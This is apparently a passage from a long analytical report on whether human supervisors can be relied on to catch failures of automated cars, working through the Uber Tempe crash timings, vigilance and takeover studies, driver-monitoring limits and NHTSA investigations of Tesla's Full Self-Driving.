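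These details refine Uber's early statement that it had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving. The software could brake fairly hard for some hazards, but the design left the most urgent ones to the operator. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, written before the final report, incorrectly states that the car alerted the driver while it suppressed the braking. That would have given the operator more than a second of warning, but she had a fifth of a second.

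Even without the one-second pause, the car would still have hit Herzberg at around 35 mph under Uber's braking limits. Uber capped the software's braking at 7 m/s² and let it build up by no more than 5 m/s² each second, so the brakes would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach their permitted maximum, and only 1.2 seconds remained. To avoid the crash, the software would have had to recognise the danger earlier or brake far more sharply.

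### When the clock starts

The next table applies the time-budget formula from six moments. It assumes braking at 0.92 g, or 9 m/s², which the police thought the car could achieve on that road. The first two rows use distances the NTSB gave, and the others use distances estimated from the recorded speeds.

| Starting moment | Time to impact | Time left in which to start braking |
|---|---|---|
| The radar detects Herzberg | 5.6 s | 4.3 s |
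| The car reaches the straight part of the road | 3.9 s | 2.6 s |
| Volvo's own warning would have sounded, had it been on | 2.5 s | Just over 1 s |
| The software registers an emergency | 1.2 s | About 0 s |
| The operator looks up | About 1 s | None |
| The car's alert sounds | 0.2 s | None |

The first row is too early a point from which to judge a human driver, because the car was then coming out of a bend under a road bridge, and drivers in a bend don't usually scan the road outside their own lane. By the time shown in the second row, the car was on the straight, 74 metres from the point of impact, and Herzberg had just entered the lane to its left, where an attentive driver would normally have been looking.

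The NTSB gives an attentive operator less time to start braking, 3.5 seconds from the radar detection and 1.9 seconds from the start of the straight, which it rounds to "2 to 4 seconds". It seems to have subtracted too much for braking by taking off the full 2.1 seconds it calculates the car would need to stop. Subtracting 2.1 from 5.6 gives 3.5, and subtracting it from 3.9 gives 1.8, within a tenth of a second of the published figure.

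But a car keeps moving forward while it brakes. In the 2.1 seconds it takes to stop, it covers a distance that would take about 1.1 seconds without braking, so only about half the stopping time should be subtracted. The distances give the same result, since the car needs 22 of the 74 metres to stop and takes 2.6 seconds to cover the other 52 at 44.8 mph.

The difference of 0.7 seconds is large compared with a human reaction time. A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react would have 0.4 seconds to spare on the published figure and 1.1 on the corrected one. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds would hit Herzberg on the published figure but just stop in time on the corrected one. The correction therefore helps Uber's case against its operator. But it assumes braking at 0.92 g, which is about as hard as the car could brake. A driver who braked firmly at 0.6 g would have 2.0 seconds to react, which is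 close to the published figure.

The time available to brake also depends on how far away a driver could have seen Herzberg. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague dressed in similar dark clothing and could see her from 194 metres away. That overstates the distance at which a driver would notice someone in practice, because the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for. Anyone who judges such a crash from dashboard video, however, is likely to underestimate how long the driver had to brake. Herzberg becomes visible in the video only about two seconds before impact, which would leave less than a second to start braking, but NTSB investigators who visited the road at the same time of night found that people could see considerably more than the camera had recorded.

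This evidence supports the finding that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The first step of the supervision defence therefore holds for the Tempe crash, provided that "could have braked" refers to someone who was watching the road.

Once the operator looked up, she no longer had time to stop the car. It needed about 20 metres to stop and had slightly less than that, so even an instant reaction would have been too late. She steered about a second after looking up and braked after about 1.7 seconds. Earlier in the trip, she had taken three seconds to resume control after an alert that the automation was switching off, though she had no need to hurry then. Any blame should therefore be for where she was looking during the five seconds before the final second, not for how slowly she reacted in it.

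She had been looking down towards her phone. The phone's records show that it streamed a television programme throughout the trip. Footage from the camera facing her shows that, while the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked there 23 times. She had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road during her previous lap. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet recorded no input from her.

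### The safeguards that were missing

When the operator looked away, very little remained to protect Herzberg, because Uber had removed other safeguards.

The Volvo's factory-installed collision warning and automatic emergency braking could both detect pedestrians, but they switched off whenever Uber's software took control. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank conflicting commands. These were real engineering problems, though Uber solved them with Volvo's help after the crash.

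Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 variations because it slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo was testing its own product. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and an ordinary XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably. The NTSB concludes that the standard system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

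Volvo's warning alone could have helped. An operator who looked up when it sounded would have had just over a second to start braking, which is still short but much longer than the 0.2 seconds between Uber's alert and the impact. The Volvo system would also have started braking 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency.

In the autumn of 2017, Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Previously, one operator watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber gave the remaining operator a tablet for the recording, and described the change as an operational decision that allowed it to run more cars. The tablet made recording simpler, but the operator had to look away from the road to use it, and nobody sat beside her who might have seen Herzberg or objected to the television programme.

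The company also did little to check that its operators were watching. It had a camera pointing at each of them but rarely reviewed the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. It knew that some operators were breaking the phone rule, because its reviews had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained nine. Investigators found no sign that anybody had reviewed this operator's recordings. She had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode and had received an award for her performance.

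The hazard was familiar to Uber. Its cars had travelled the route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they regularly met jaywalkers. Uber trained them for this on a closed course with motorised dummies. It prepared its staff for an event that its software was not designed to predict, so the crash is a clear case of a company relying on a human to cover a known weakness.

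The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It said Uber contributed through inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which it traced to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, with drugs in her blood that may have impaired her judgement, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

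The NTSB does not assign fault or blame when it names a "probable cause," though the phrase sounds like a verdict and a company could quote it as one. Federal law also bars the agency's accident reports from evidence in civil claims for damages. Its findings are compatible with one another, because either an attentive operator or the safety system that Uber had switched off would probably have prevented the crash.

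### Waiting to see whether the car will brake

The time budgets for Tempe apply to a driver who starts to react as soon as the pedestrian comes into view. But someone supervising an automated car has a reason to wait, because the car is supposed to brake by itself and usually does. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, so even a conscientious operator who saw Herzberg might have waited a moment for the software to respond.

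The car's movements could also have misled her. It was slowing slightly from about 1.5 seconds before impact because it was due to turn right at the next junction. A watching operator could easily have taken this for a response to the pedestrian.

A supervisor who waits to see whether an automated car will brake has less time to intervene. Suppose the car approaches a stop sign at 45 mph. If it normally brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², it will start braking 67 metres before the line. Until then, a car that is about to run the sign looks the same as one that is about to stop. After that, the supervisor can still stop the car by braking hard, at 8 m/s², but must start at least 25 metres before the line. The car covers the 42 metres between those points in about 2.1 seconds.

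The supervisor has 2.1 seconds to notice that the automation has not braked and to press the brake, with no sound or jolt to signal the failure. If moving to the brake and pressing it takes 1.5 seconds, that leaves 0.6 seconds to notice. Someone driving the car manually who sees the sign from 150 metres has 6.2 seconds to start the same emergency stop. The supervisor loses two-thirds of that time waiting for the automation to brake.

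In general, if a car normally slows at a rate *b* and can slow at most at a rate *a*, a supervisor who waits for normal braking to begin has:

(*v* / 2) × (1/*b* − 1/*a*)

The more gently the car normally brakes, the longer the supervisor has to react. If the car habitually brakes later and harder, at 4.5 m/s², it starts only 45 metres from the line, and the supervisor has about one second instead of 2.1. Late braking can therefore be unsafe even in a car that always stops, because the supervisor can't tell whether it will stop until very little time is left. A crash at 30 mph would do less harm, but the supervisor would have only 1.4 seconds, because comfortable braking begins closer to the line at that speed.

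A company can fairly reply that a prudent owner could cover the brake at every junction and press it at the first doubt. This is good advice, and a driver who ignores it may deserve some blame. But the doubt arises at every stop sign, and an owner who always braked before the car did would be doing the driving that the feature is meant to do. Uber's engineers also had to choose between reacting early and avoiding needless braking, and they made their software wait a second. A company that builds in such a delay should expect its supervisors to hesitate too.

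Some failures become visible even later. When NHTSA, the federal car-safety regulator, opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving in October 2025, it had 18 complaints and one media report about how cars behaved at red lights with the system on. These described, among other things, cars that failed to stop fully and cars that failed to stay stopped until the light changed. A supervisor who has watched a car stop correctly has good reason to think the difficult part is over. Some complainants also said the system gave no warning of what it was about to do. The regulator also had six crash reports in which a car drove into a junction against a red light and hit another vehicle. Fortune (2026) reports that the whole investigation covers 58 incidents of reported traffic violations. The regulator set out to examine these reports, and they don't show how often the system makes such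 mistakes.

Drivers have even less time to brake when the car turns across traffic. Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, describes a fatal crash in which a 2026 Tesla Model Y turned left at 24 mph in front of a pickup truck that had the right of way. Tesla's filing with the regulator lists the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". At 24 mph, a hard stop takes about 7 metres, roughly the width of two traffic lanes. If the system made the turn, a supervising driver who waited until the car had begun to cross the oncoming lane could not have stopped it before it reached the truck's path.

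### A stop sign in New Jersey

A crash in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, on 6 July 2025 resembles the one in the stop-sign calculation, but the facts needed to confirm the match are missing. A Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, according to the police spokesman quoted in Daily Voice's *82-Year-Old Killed In Buena Vista Crash After Tesla Fails To Stop*. The Civic's driver, Stephen Field, died, and the four people in the Tesla were injured. The police account did not mention driver assistance.

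More than a year later, Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a partly redacted report that Tesla had filed with the regulator. That report also gave the system's status as "Verified Engaged". This does not rule out an ordinary human error, although Lambert treats it as proof against one. Manufacturers must report a crash if a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. At 45 mph a car covers 600 metres in 30 seconds, so the driver could have taken over well before the stop sign.

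Even a system that is on at impact may not be controlling the car. In June 2026 a Tesla with Full Self-Driving engaged left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed into a house. The NTSB's preliminary account, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), reports that the driver had manually overridden the system before the crash. The driver in Buena Vista could also have overridden the system.

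It is also unconfirmed how fast that car was going, whether it had begun to slow down, whether the driver touched a pedal, and from how far away the sign was visible. The time available to brake depends on all of these except the pedal use, which would show how the driver used that time. According to Tesla's report, the company holds data from the car's event recorder and its remote data link. A record of speed, braking and system status over the last 150 metres would show who was controlling the car, whether it began to slow where a normal stop begins, and, if it did not, how many seconds the driver had left to brake.

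## Estimating whether the supervisor will be watching

Having enough time to brake helps only if the driver brakes. In the formula for crashes that drivers fail to prevent, *w* is the share of avoidable hazards at which drivers brake. It is much harder to estimate than a stopping distance because dangerous failures are rare, and nobody can ethically stage them for unsuspecting people on public roads. Researchers rely on simulators, test tracks and cameras in borrowed cars, and each leaves something out.

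Supervisors fail to brake for several reasons, which need different remedies. Vigilance, the ability to keep looking for something that rarely happens, declines within a single drive, even in people who are trying hard. Automation complacency builds over weeks, as drivers who have never needed to step in begin to look away more. Drivers can also look straight at a hazard but wrongly expect the car to handle it. A rest may restore vigilance but does little about complacency, and a camera that tracks the driver's eyes can't detect a false expectation.

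### Forty minutes of watching

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, had people watch the road for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, the participants detected fewer hazards and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. They detected 30% fewer at the end than at the beginning, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving* (2018).

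A 30% fall in detections can mean a much larger percentage rise in misses. If a group of drivers detected 90 of every 100 hazards at the start of a drive and 30% fewer at the end, their detections would fall to 63 and their misses would rise from 10 to 37.

The participants rated the task as demanding and stressful and found it hard to stay engaged, which suggests that laziness did not cause the decline. Auto Dealer Today's *Study* (2019) reports that a follow-up experiment by researchers at Rice University and Texas Tech also found a decline, of up to 21% after 40 minutes. In Rice University's *Warning* (2019), the lead author, Eric Greenlee, says that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, and that the research shows they do not.

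These experiments are a reason to question the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's suggested baseline of a 15-minute break every two hours. If performance declines within 40 minutes, a safety driver could spend most of each shift below their best.

But a simulator can't show how large the decline would be on a real road. Participants can't get hurt, so they may try less hard than they would in traffic. On the other hand, researchers have to present many hazards in 40 minutes to measure a detection rate, and frequent hazards help people stay ready for the next one. The owner of a good Level 2 car may go months without meeting a failure, which a 40-minute experiment can't reproduce.

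### Getting used to a car that works

As automation improves, drivers pay less attention to it and become less able to take over when it fails. Engineers call this part of the problem an "irony of automation." Drivers' own experience with the automation encourages their inattention.

Suppose an owner drives 3,000 miles without having to rescue the car. If the car needed rescuing every 1,000 miles on average, the chance of such a good run would be only about 5%. The owner therefore has fairly strong evidence that failures are rarer than one in 1,000 miles, but hardly any evidence about whether they are rarer than one in 100,000. If the rate is one in 100,000, most owners will drive for years before they see a failure, but a fleet of 100,000 such cars, each driven 1,000 miles a month, will need about 1,000 rescues a month.

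The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, looked for complacency by lending people cars and filming them in a four-week trial. It ran the trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and reported the results in 2020. By the end, drivers using Volvo's Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. The trial was small, and it measured what drivers did with their hands and eyes, not whether they would have caught a failure.

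NHTSA's *Naturalistic study of level 2 driving automation functions* is older and larger, and its results are more reassuring. In it, 120 drivers each borrowed a car for four weeks. They drove 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both on. Drivers did other things at the wheel, but this was not related to whether they were using the automation, and they responded well when the car prompted them to intervene. Across all the driving, there were five minor crashes and 66 near-crashes, and the study found no statistical relationship between the rate of these events and how much of the automation was on.

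The absence of a serious crash over 70,384 miles means little. *Safety Drivers for Robocars* gives a rough rate of one police-reported crash every 500,000 miles, so ordinary driving over that distance would produce about a seventh of a crash. Four weeks may also be too short for complacency to develop fully, and earlier Level 2 systems probably made enough mistakes to keep their drivers busy. A driver who relies on a newer system for nearly every trip gets much less practice correcting mistakes. Drivers in both trials also knew they were being filmed, which would tend to make them behave better than usual.

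### Looking at the obstacle and hitting it

A driver can be alert, have both hands on the wheel, look at an obstacle and still drive into it. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes three test-track experiments with 106 drivers in all. In two of them, 76 drivers met an obstacle that their car would not avoid.

Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself. Someone in the back seat was actually driving, a setup researchers call a Wizard of Oz study. The researchers told participants to watch the road and intervene whenever necessary, and warned them that the system might not handle objects in the lane. When participants looked away too long or too often, the researchers reminded them to pay attention.

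The XC90 followed another car for 30 minutes without trouble, at up to 70 km/h. Then the car in front swerved out of the lane, revealing a garbage bag or an inflatable dummy car about 60 metres ahead. The XC90 neither braked nor gave a warning. At 70 km/h a hard stop takes about 24 metres, so drivers had just under two seconds to start braking, although they could also steer around the object.

Of the 76 drivers, 55 avoided the object and 21 (28%) hit it, the same counts as in the slides of Ljung Aust (2020), *How do we know the driver is in the loop*. All 21 were looking at the object when they crashed. With so few drivers, the true crash rate for this test could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

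*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses the videos to determine when each driver showed surprise, touched the wheel, steered and braked. The drivers who crashed were generally later at every step, and some hit the object without touching the wheel. Thirty of the 76 drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel throughout, but this neither prevented crashes nor made drivers respond sooner.

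The drivers' own accounts help explain this. Of those who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, and 77% said they had realised too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed. But participants rated their trust after the event, and a driver who has just hit something without braking may well decide that he must have trusted the car. The ratings are therefore better evidence of how drivers explained the crash than of what they believed beforehand.

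Inattention also contributed. An analysis of the preceding half hour found that 70% of the drivers who crashed had paid little visual attention to the road ahead. They were looking in the right direction at the end, but may have understood less of what was happening.

None of the 76 participants met the obstacle while driving manually, so the tests can't show how many would have hit it anyway. Some may also have assumed that the people in the back seat wouldn't let them crash. Drivers hit the bag and the dummy car at similar rates, which counts against the possibility that they thought a bag was not worth avoiding.

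*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compares the two kinds of driving in a simulator. When a hazard developed, people supervising Level 2 automation began their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later than people driving manually, and came closer in time to a collision. This is consistent with supervisors losing time by waiting to see whether the car will respond.

### Takeovers with and without a warning

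Most research on how quickly drivers take over has studied cars that signal them to do so. In a 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues found that drivers took over sooner when the situation was urgent, when the signal was a sound or vibration, and when they had already practised a takeover in the same experiment. They took longer if they were holding a phone or tablet, or looking at something other than the road.

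Average takeover times in this literature, often around two or three seconds, would be misleading if a company cited them to show that its drivers can respond in time to a silent failure. Researchers start timing when a takeover request sounds, and the request tells the driver that something is wrong and that the car will not deal with it. After a silent failure, the driver has to work this out before the reaction measured in these studies can begin.

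An average takeover time can also leave out the worst cases, because a driver who never takes over has no takeover time to include. If eight of ten drivers take over in two seconds and the other two crash without responding, the average is still two seconds.

*The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020) compares the silent test with a second experiment, in which drivers received a warning. They used a system they did not have to watch, for less than 15 minutes at a time, and the car then asked them to take over shortly before a road-work zone came into view. Every driver took control and avoided a collision, and they drove much as they did after manual driving.

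So drivers who did not have to watch the road did better than drivers who were looking straight at an obstacle. The warning is the obvious explanation, but the tests also differed in the hazard and the length of the drive. The experiment with the warning had only 17 participants (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, *Automation Aftereffects*), so even with no crashes, the true crash rate could be as high as about 16%.

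A company can't fix silent failures simply by adding such a warning, because the car can only warn of a problem that its software has detected, and in a silent failure the software typically hasn't detected one. Uber's system detected Elaine Herzberg by radar more than four seconds before it registered an emergency.

In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) at Delft University of Technology studied silent failures directly by putting 24 people in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The simulated car drove along a two-lane road at 50 km/h and repeatedly pulled into the oncoming lane to overtake. Once in every automated drive, it steered towards a motorcyclist that it had supposedly failed to detect, and only the participant could prevent a collision.

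Each participant used two kinds of automation. In one, the human and the software steered together continuously, and each could sense the force the other applied to the wheel. In the other, the software steered until the human turned the wheel firmly, then gave way. Participants reacted to the failure sooner when they shared the steering, and kept a larger time margin from the motorcyclist. Design can therefore make a human supervisor more effective, perhaps because a person who is already steering doesn't have to rejoin the task. Some of the difference in reaction times may come from how the researchers measured them, since they used a different sign of the driver's response in each condition.

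The participants' sense of control was a poor guide to their performance. Participants reported more control after drives in which they had reacted late, the opposite of what George and colleagues had predicted. One possible reason is that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which feels more like being in charge. An owner's confidence that he could always step in is therefore weak evidence that he could.

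This experiment can't supply a value for *w*. The researchers warned participants that the automation might cause collisions, and it failed in all eight automated drives, each lasting less than two minutes. Participants had little time to get bored and no reason to become complacent. They also had no pedals, so the experiment tested steering rather than braking. George and colleagues treat their results as preliminary evidence for a way of evaluating human control, not as findings about drivers in general.

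### Interrupting a car that is doing the right thing

A driver who intervenes can also make a safe situation dangerous. If the car is already swerving around an obstacle, a driver who grabs the wheel may steer back towards it. Braking hard for no reason may cause a rear-end collision.

In *Do you trust me* (2023), researchers at Virginia Tech and Ford tested how drivers respond when an automated car makes a sudden but correct manoeuvre. First, 36 volunteers spent about two hours on public roads in a car that appeared to drive itself, and for most of the route they did not have to watch it. Then, on a test track, the participant's car had to avoid a cardboard box. It braked if the car in front moved aside and swerved if the car in front braked, in both cases at about 0.3 g, roughly the rate of comfortable braking at a stop sign.

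Only two participants intervened, one during a swerve and one during braking, and both did so safely. Eleven reached for the controls. Most were looking towards the road when the manoeuvre began and let the car complete it.

This study found no harm from intervention, but two successful interventions are too few to estimate how often interventions go wrong. The manoeuvres were also fairly gentle, and the lead car was the only other traffic. Participants may have trusted the researcher in the back seat, who had a second set of controls, as much as they trusted the automation.

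*Do you trust me* reviews earlier simulator studies that provide evidence of harm from driver intervention. In one, between 16% and 26% of drivers intervened while the car was braking hard for a vehicle that had cut in, and some of these interventions led to collisions. In another, more than half intervened while the car was carrying out a manoeuvre meant to bring it to a safe state. Two further experiments required drivers to take over during an emergency manoeuvre. When the car was changing lanes, they tended to leave the lane unsafely or hit an obstacle, and when it was braking, they tended to brake too strongly or change lanes unnecessarily. Because drivers were required to take over, these two experiments do not show how often they would choose to intervene.

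Most of these studies concern Level 3 systems, but a Level 2 driver must also decide when to intervene. Drivers who wait until they are certain will sometimes act too late, but if they act at the first doubt, they will sometimes interrupt a car that was about to do the right thing. Companies should therefore count the crashes their supervisors cause as well as those they prevent.

### What driver monitoring detects

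Driver monitoring usually relies on a sensor in the steering system, a camera in the cabin, or both. The steering sensor detects the small forces a driver's hands put on the wheel. It can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road, and it can miss hands that rest on the wheel without turning it. One of the users interviewed for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* found it hard to get a Tesla to detect their hands on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Another sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while on a phone call, until the car beeped and made the driver take over. In the Volvo tests, having hands on the wheel did not prevent crashes.

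A camera can more directly show whether the driver is watching, since it can follow the driver's face and eyes. But Tesla's camera monitoring will not activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes, according to the owner's manual cited in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Digital Trends also mentions reports of owners fooling the camera with plastic dolls' heads.

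Even a perfect camera would detect only where the driver is looking. In the Volvo tests, drivers who were slow to respond to reminders were more likely to crash, and a monitoring system could make good use of that. But drivers who kept their gaze fixed too steadily on the centre of the road were also more likely to crash, and a simple monitoring system would probably rate them as very attentive.

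Victor and colleagues found that reminders were effective at keeping drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, yet 28% of the drivers hit the object. All 76 drivers were subject to the reminders, so the tests can't show how many more would have crashed without them. The results suggest that reminders address one cause of missed hazards but not another.

Drivers may also learn to respond to warnings without becoming more attentive. In a study the IIHS published in 2024, people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month learned the pattern of the warnings and began to respond faster, so the warnings escalated less often. But they also spent more time on other activities between warnings. A company that looked only at its warning logs might conclude from the fall in escalated warnings that its drivers had become more attentive.

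In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls were insufficient to prevent misuse. The recall update made the visual alerts more prominent and let the car suspend the steering feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In April 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was enough, after finding crashes in cars that already had it. Those crashes show that the update didn't prevent every failure of attention, but finding out whether it prevented some would require comparing crash rates with and without it, for similar drivers on similar roads.

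Another approach is to have the human drive and the computer take control only when an eye tracker detects that the human is distracted. Researchers have tried this in a simulator with 91 participants. The approach is appealing because steering and braking give the human a continuous task instead of an hour of waiting for a rare mistake.

### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into a closed section of Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car. The California Highway Patrol had closed the lanes after an earlier fatal crash. According to Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on* (2026), flares and cones marked the closure and several emergency vehicles had their lights flashing. Two officers inside the patrol car were seriously injured. KQED's *After Sleeping Tesla Driver Crashes Into Patrol Car, CHP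 Investigates* reports that two others who had been standing behind it ran out of the way.

The Tesla's driver, a 22-year-old from Sacramento, told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on. Investigators said he was not drunk. According to Digital Trends, they had not independently confirmed that the system was active at impact, nor had they released the car's model or software version. Infobae's *Un Tesla chocó contra una patrulla en California mientras su conductor dormía* (2026) reports that a week after the crash, the police had not said whether the car had warned the driver, whether he had responded, or whether he faced charges.

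The driver's admission of falling asleep at the wheel is fairly credible, since people rarely gain by admitting that. The claim that the car was driving itself needs support from the car's data because it could shift some of the blame to Tesla.

If both parts are true, the monitoring could have failed to prevent the crash in several ways. The camera may not have detected that his eyes were closed, perhaps because the cabin was too dark at midnight. The car may have detected it and sounded warnings that didn't wake him. Or he may have fallen asleep only moments before the crash, too late for the warnings to escalate. Land Line's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ crashes pile up in California* quotes Tesla as saying that the system displays "a series of escalating warnings requiring a driver response". When a driver is asleep, safety depends heavily on what the car does if he doesn't respond.

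The Highway Patrol's public statement stressed that drivers remain responsible for operating their vehicles safely, whatever technology they use, but this doesn't help predict how many other drivers will fall asleep. Digital Trends reports that a US congressman cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers when he pressed the Department of Transportation about Tesla's monitoring. The videos don't show how often drivers fall asleep, but a company that relies on its customers to brake can't reasonably assume that all of them will be awake.

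## Checking what the driver knew about the system's limits

A driver who is awake and watching the road may not know that the car is about to make a mistake. In low sun, for example, the driver may be able to see a stopped lorry that the car's cameras have lost in the glare. A driver who doesn't know that glare affects the cameras has no reason to brake early. Anyone judging the supervision defence therefore has to ask what the driver knew as well as where the driver was looking.

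### What the company can learn and the owner can't

A fault can be obvious to a company even when most of its customers have not seen it. In a made-up example, suppose an owner makes 1,000 automated trips a year, 20 of them into low sun. The system mishandles one in 100 of the low-sun trips and never fails otherwise. The owner has an 82% chance of seeing no failures that year. A company with a million such cars would have about 200,000 failures a year to study, and could work out what they had in common. If it told its customers, they could drive the low-sun trips themselves, avoid all the failures and still use the automation for 98% of their trips.

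In January 2026, Tesla was answering NHTSA's questions about traffic violations by cars using Full Self-Driving. It told the regulator that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could review about 300 a day (Electrek, 2026). Many of these records probably don't describe violations, since Tesla said its keyword search had returned many unrelated items (Asianet Newsable, 2026). A company can evidently hold evidence of a fault without having noticed it, but unlike an owner, it can search its records.

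An owner who read the public crash reports would find important parts missing. In its report on the left-turn crash with a pickup truck in Batavia, Illinois, Tesla blacked out how the crash happened, which software version the car had, and whether the system was meant to be used on that road, according to *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash* (Lambert, 2026). Tesla claimed that these details were confidential business information. It also redacted its report on a car that crossed a median and killed a man, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026). Without the software version and the type of road, other owners can't tell whether their cars might do the same thing on their routes.

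Software updates also make an owner's experience outdated. In November 2026 Tesla began releasing version 15 of Full Self-Driving to early-access users. In the release notes, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". If the claim is right, the car is much safer, but the figure doesn't help anyone supervise it. The new version might need a critical intervention every 25,000 miles or every 250,000, depending on the old version's rate, and the claim leaves out where the remaining failures happen.

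The same update made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, so an owner who had come to rely on the car to warn him when he looked away would have to relearn when it does. Tesla also added a display of what the system plans to do, which could help the driver notice a mistake before the car makes it. But the driver has to look at a screen to use it, and because the plan is based on what the cameras detected, it may look sensible even when they have missed something.

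### What a good supervisor would need to know

To supervise well, a driver needs to know which situations the system handles badly, what a failure looks like, and how late the signs appear. Suppose a driver knows that the car sometimes fails to brake for stopped traffic in low sun, that the failure looks like normal cruising, and that any warning comes in the last second. That driver will take over as soon as the sun is in front of the car. A driver who knows only that the system can make mistakes has to treat every moment as equally dangerous, and people can't keep that up for long.

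A company can tell drivers about the failures it has found in its software, even though it doesn't know every way the software can fail. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium recommends doing this for paid safety drivers.

| What the supervisor needs to know | Safety driver, under the Consortium's guide | Owner of a Level 2 car |
|---|---|---|
| Which situations go badly | Briefings, at least daily, on known limits | Manual, website and messages on the screen |
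| What a failure looks like | Instructors inject faults on a closed course | Usually finds out on public roads |
| How late it shows | Practice at taking over from those faults | Usually finds out when a failure happens |
| What the latest software changed | Briefings, at least daily | Release notes |

Real safety drivers may get less than the guide recommends. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) describe a 2023 study by Chu and colleagues of 26 safety drivers, who relied heavily on tips from one another to cope with defective algorithms and unpredictable behaviour. They also learned to brake, steer or take over before the software could go wrong. This probably kept them safe, but a company that counts only visible failures could mistake the effect of these interventions for an improvement in the software.

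Owners can also trade tips, on internet forums for instance, but they rarely drive the same route in the same version of the car. They can learn little about the car's limits from how it drives. Unlike a Level 3 system, a Level 2 system needs constant supervision, but Mukherjee and colleagues quote 2018 guidance in which NHTSA acknowledges that a very good Level 2 system and a Level 3 system may look the same to an average driver.

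### The investigation into poor visibility

NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving leaves drivers unaware of its limits. The system relies entirely on cameras, and glare, fog and airborne dust can degrade their images. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect poor camera visibility and warn the driver.

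On 18 March 2026 the regulator opened an engineering analysis, EA26002, into whether this software detects poor visibility and warns drivers in time for them to respond. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), estimates that it covers 3,203,754 vehicles. According to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*, an engineering analysis is the agency's highest level of investigation and often the last step before a recall.

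The investigation covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system either failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla filed its report on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, so it is at best a partial remedy. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. According to NHTSA's summary of its preliminary evaluation, Tesla announced a "direct photon-counting" technique in an April 2025 earnings call and said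 it eliminates the problem with glare. An owner who heard that claim could reasonably have believed that sun glare was no longer a problem for the system.

Nine crashes are very few for 3.2 million vehicles, but the true number may be higher. Tesla told the regulator that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly. Nobody can calculate a crash rate without knowing how many miles the cars drove in poor visibility with the system on.

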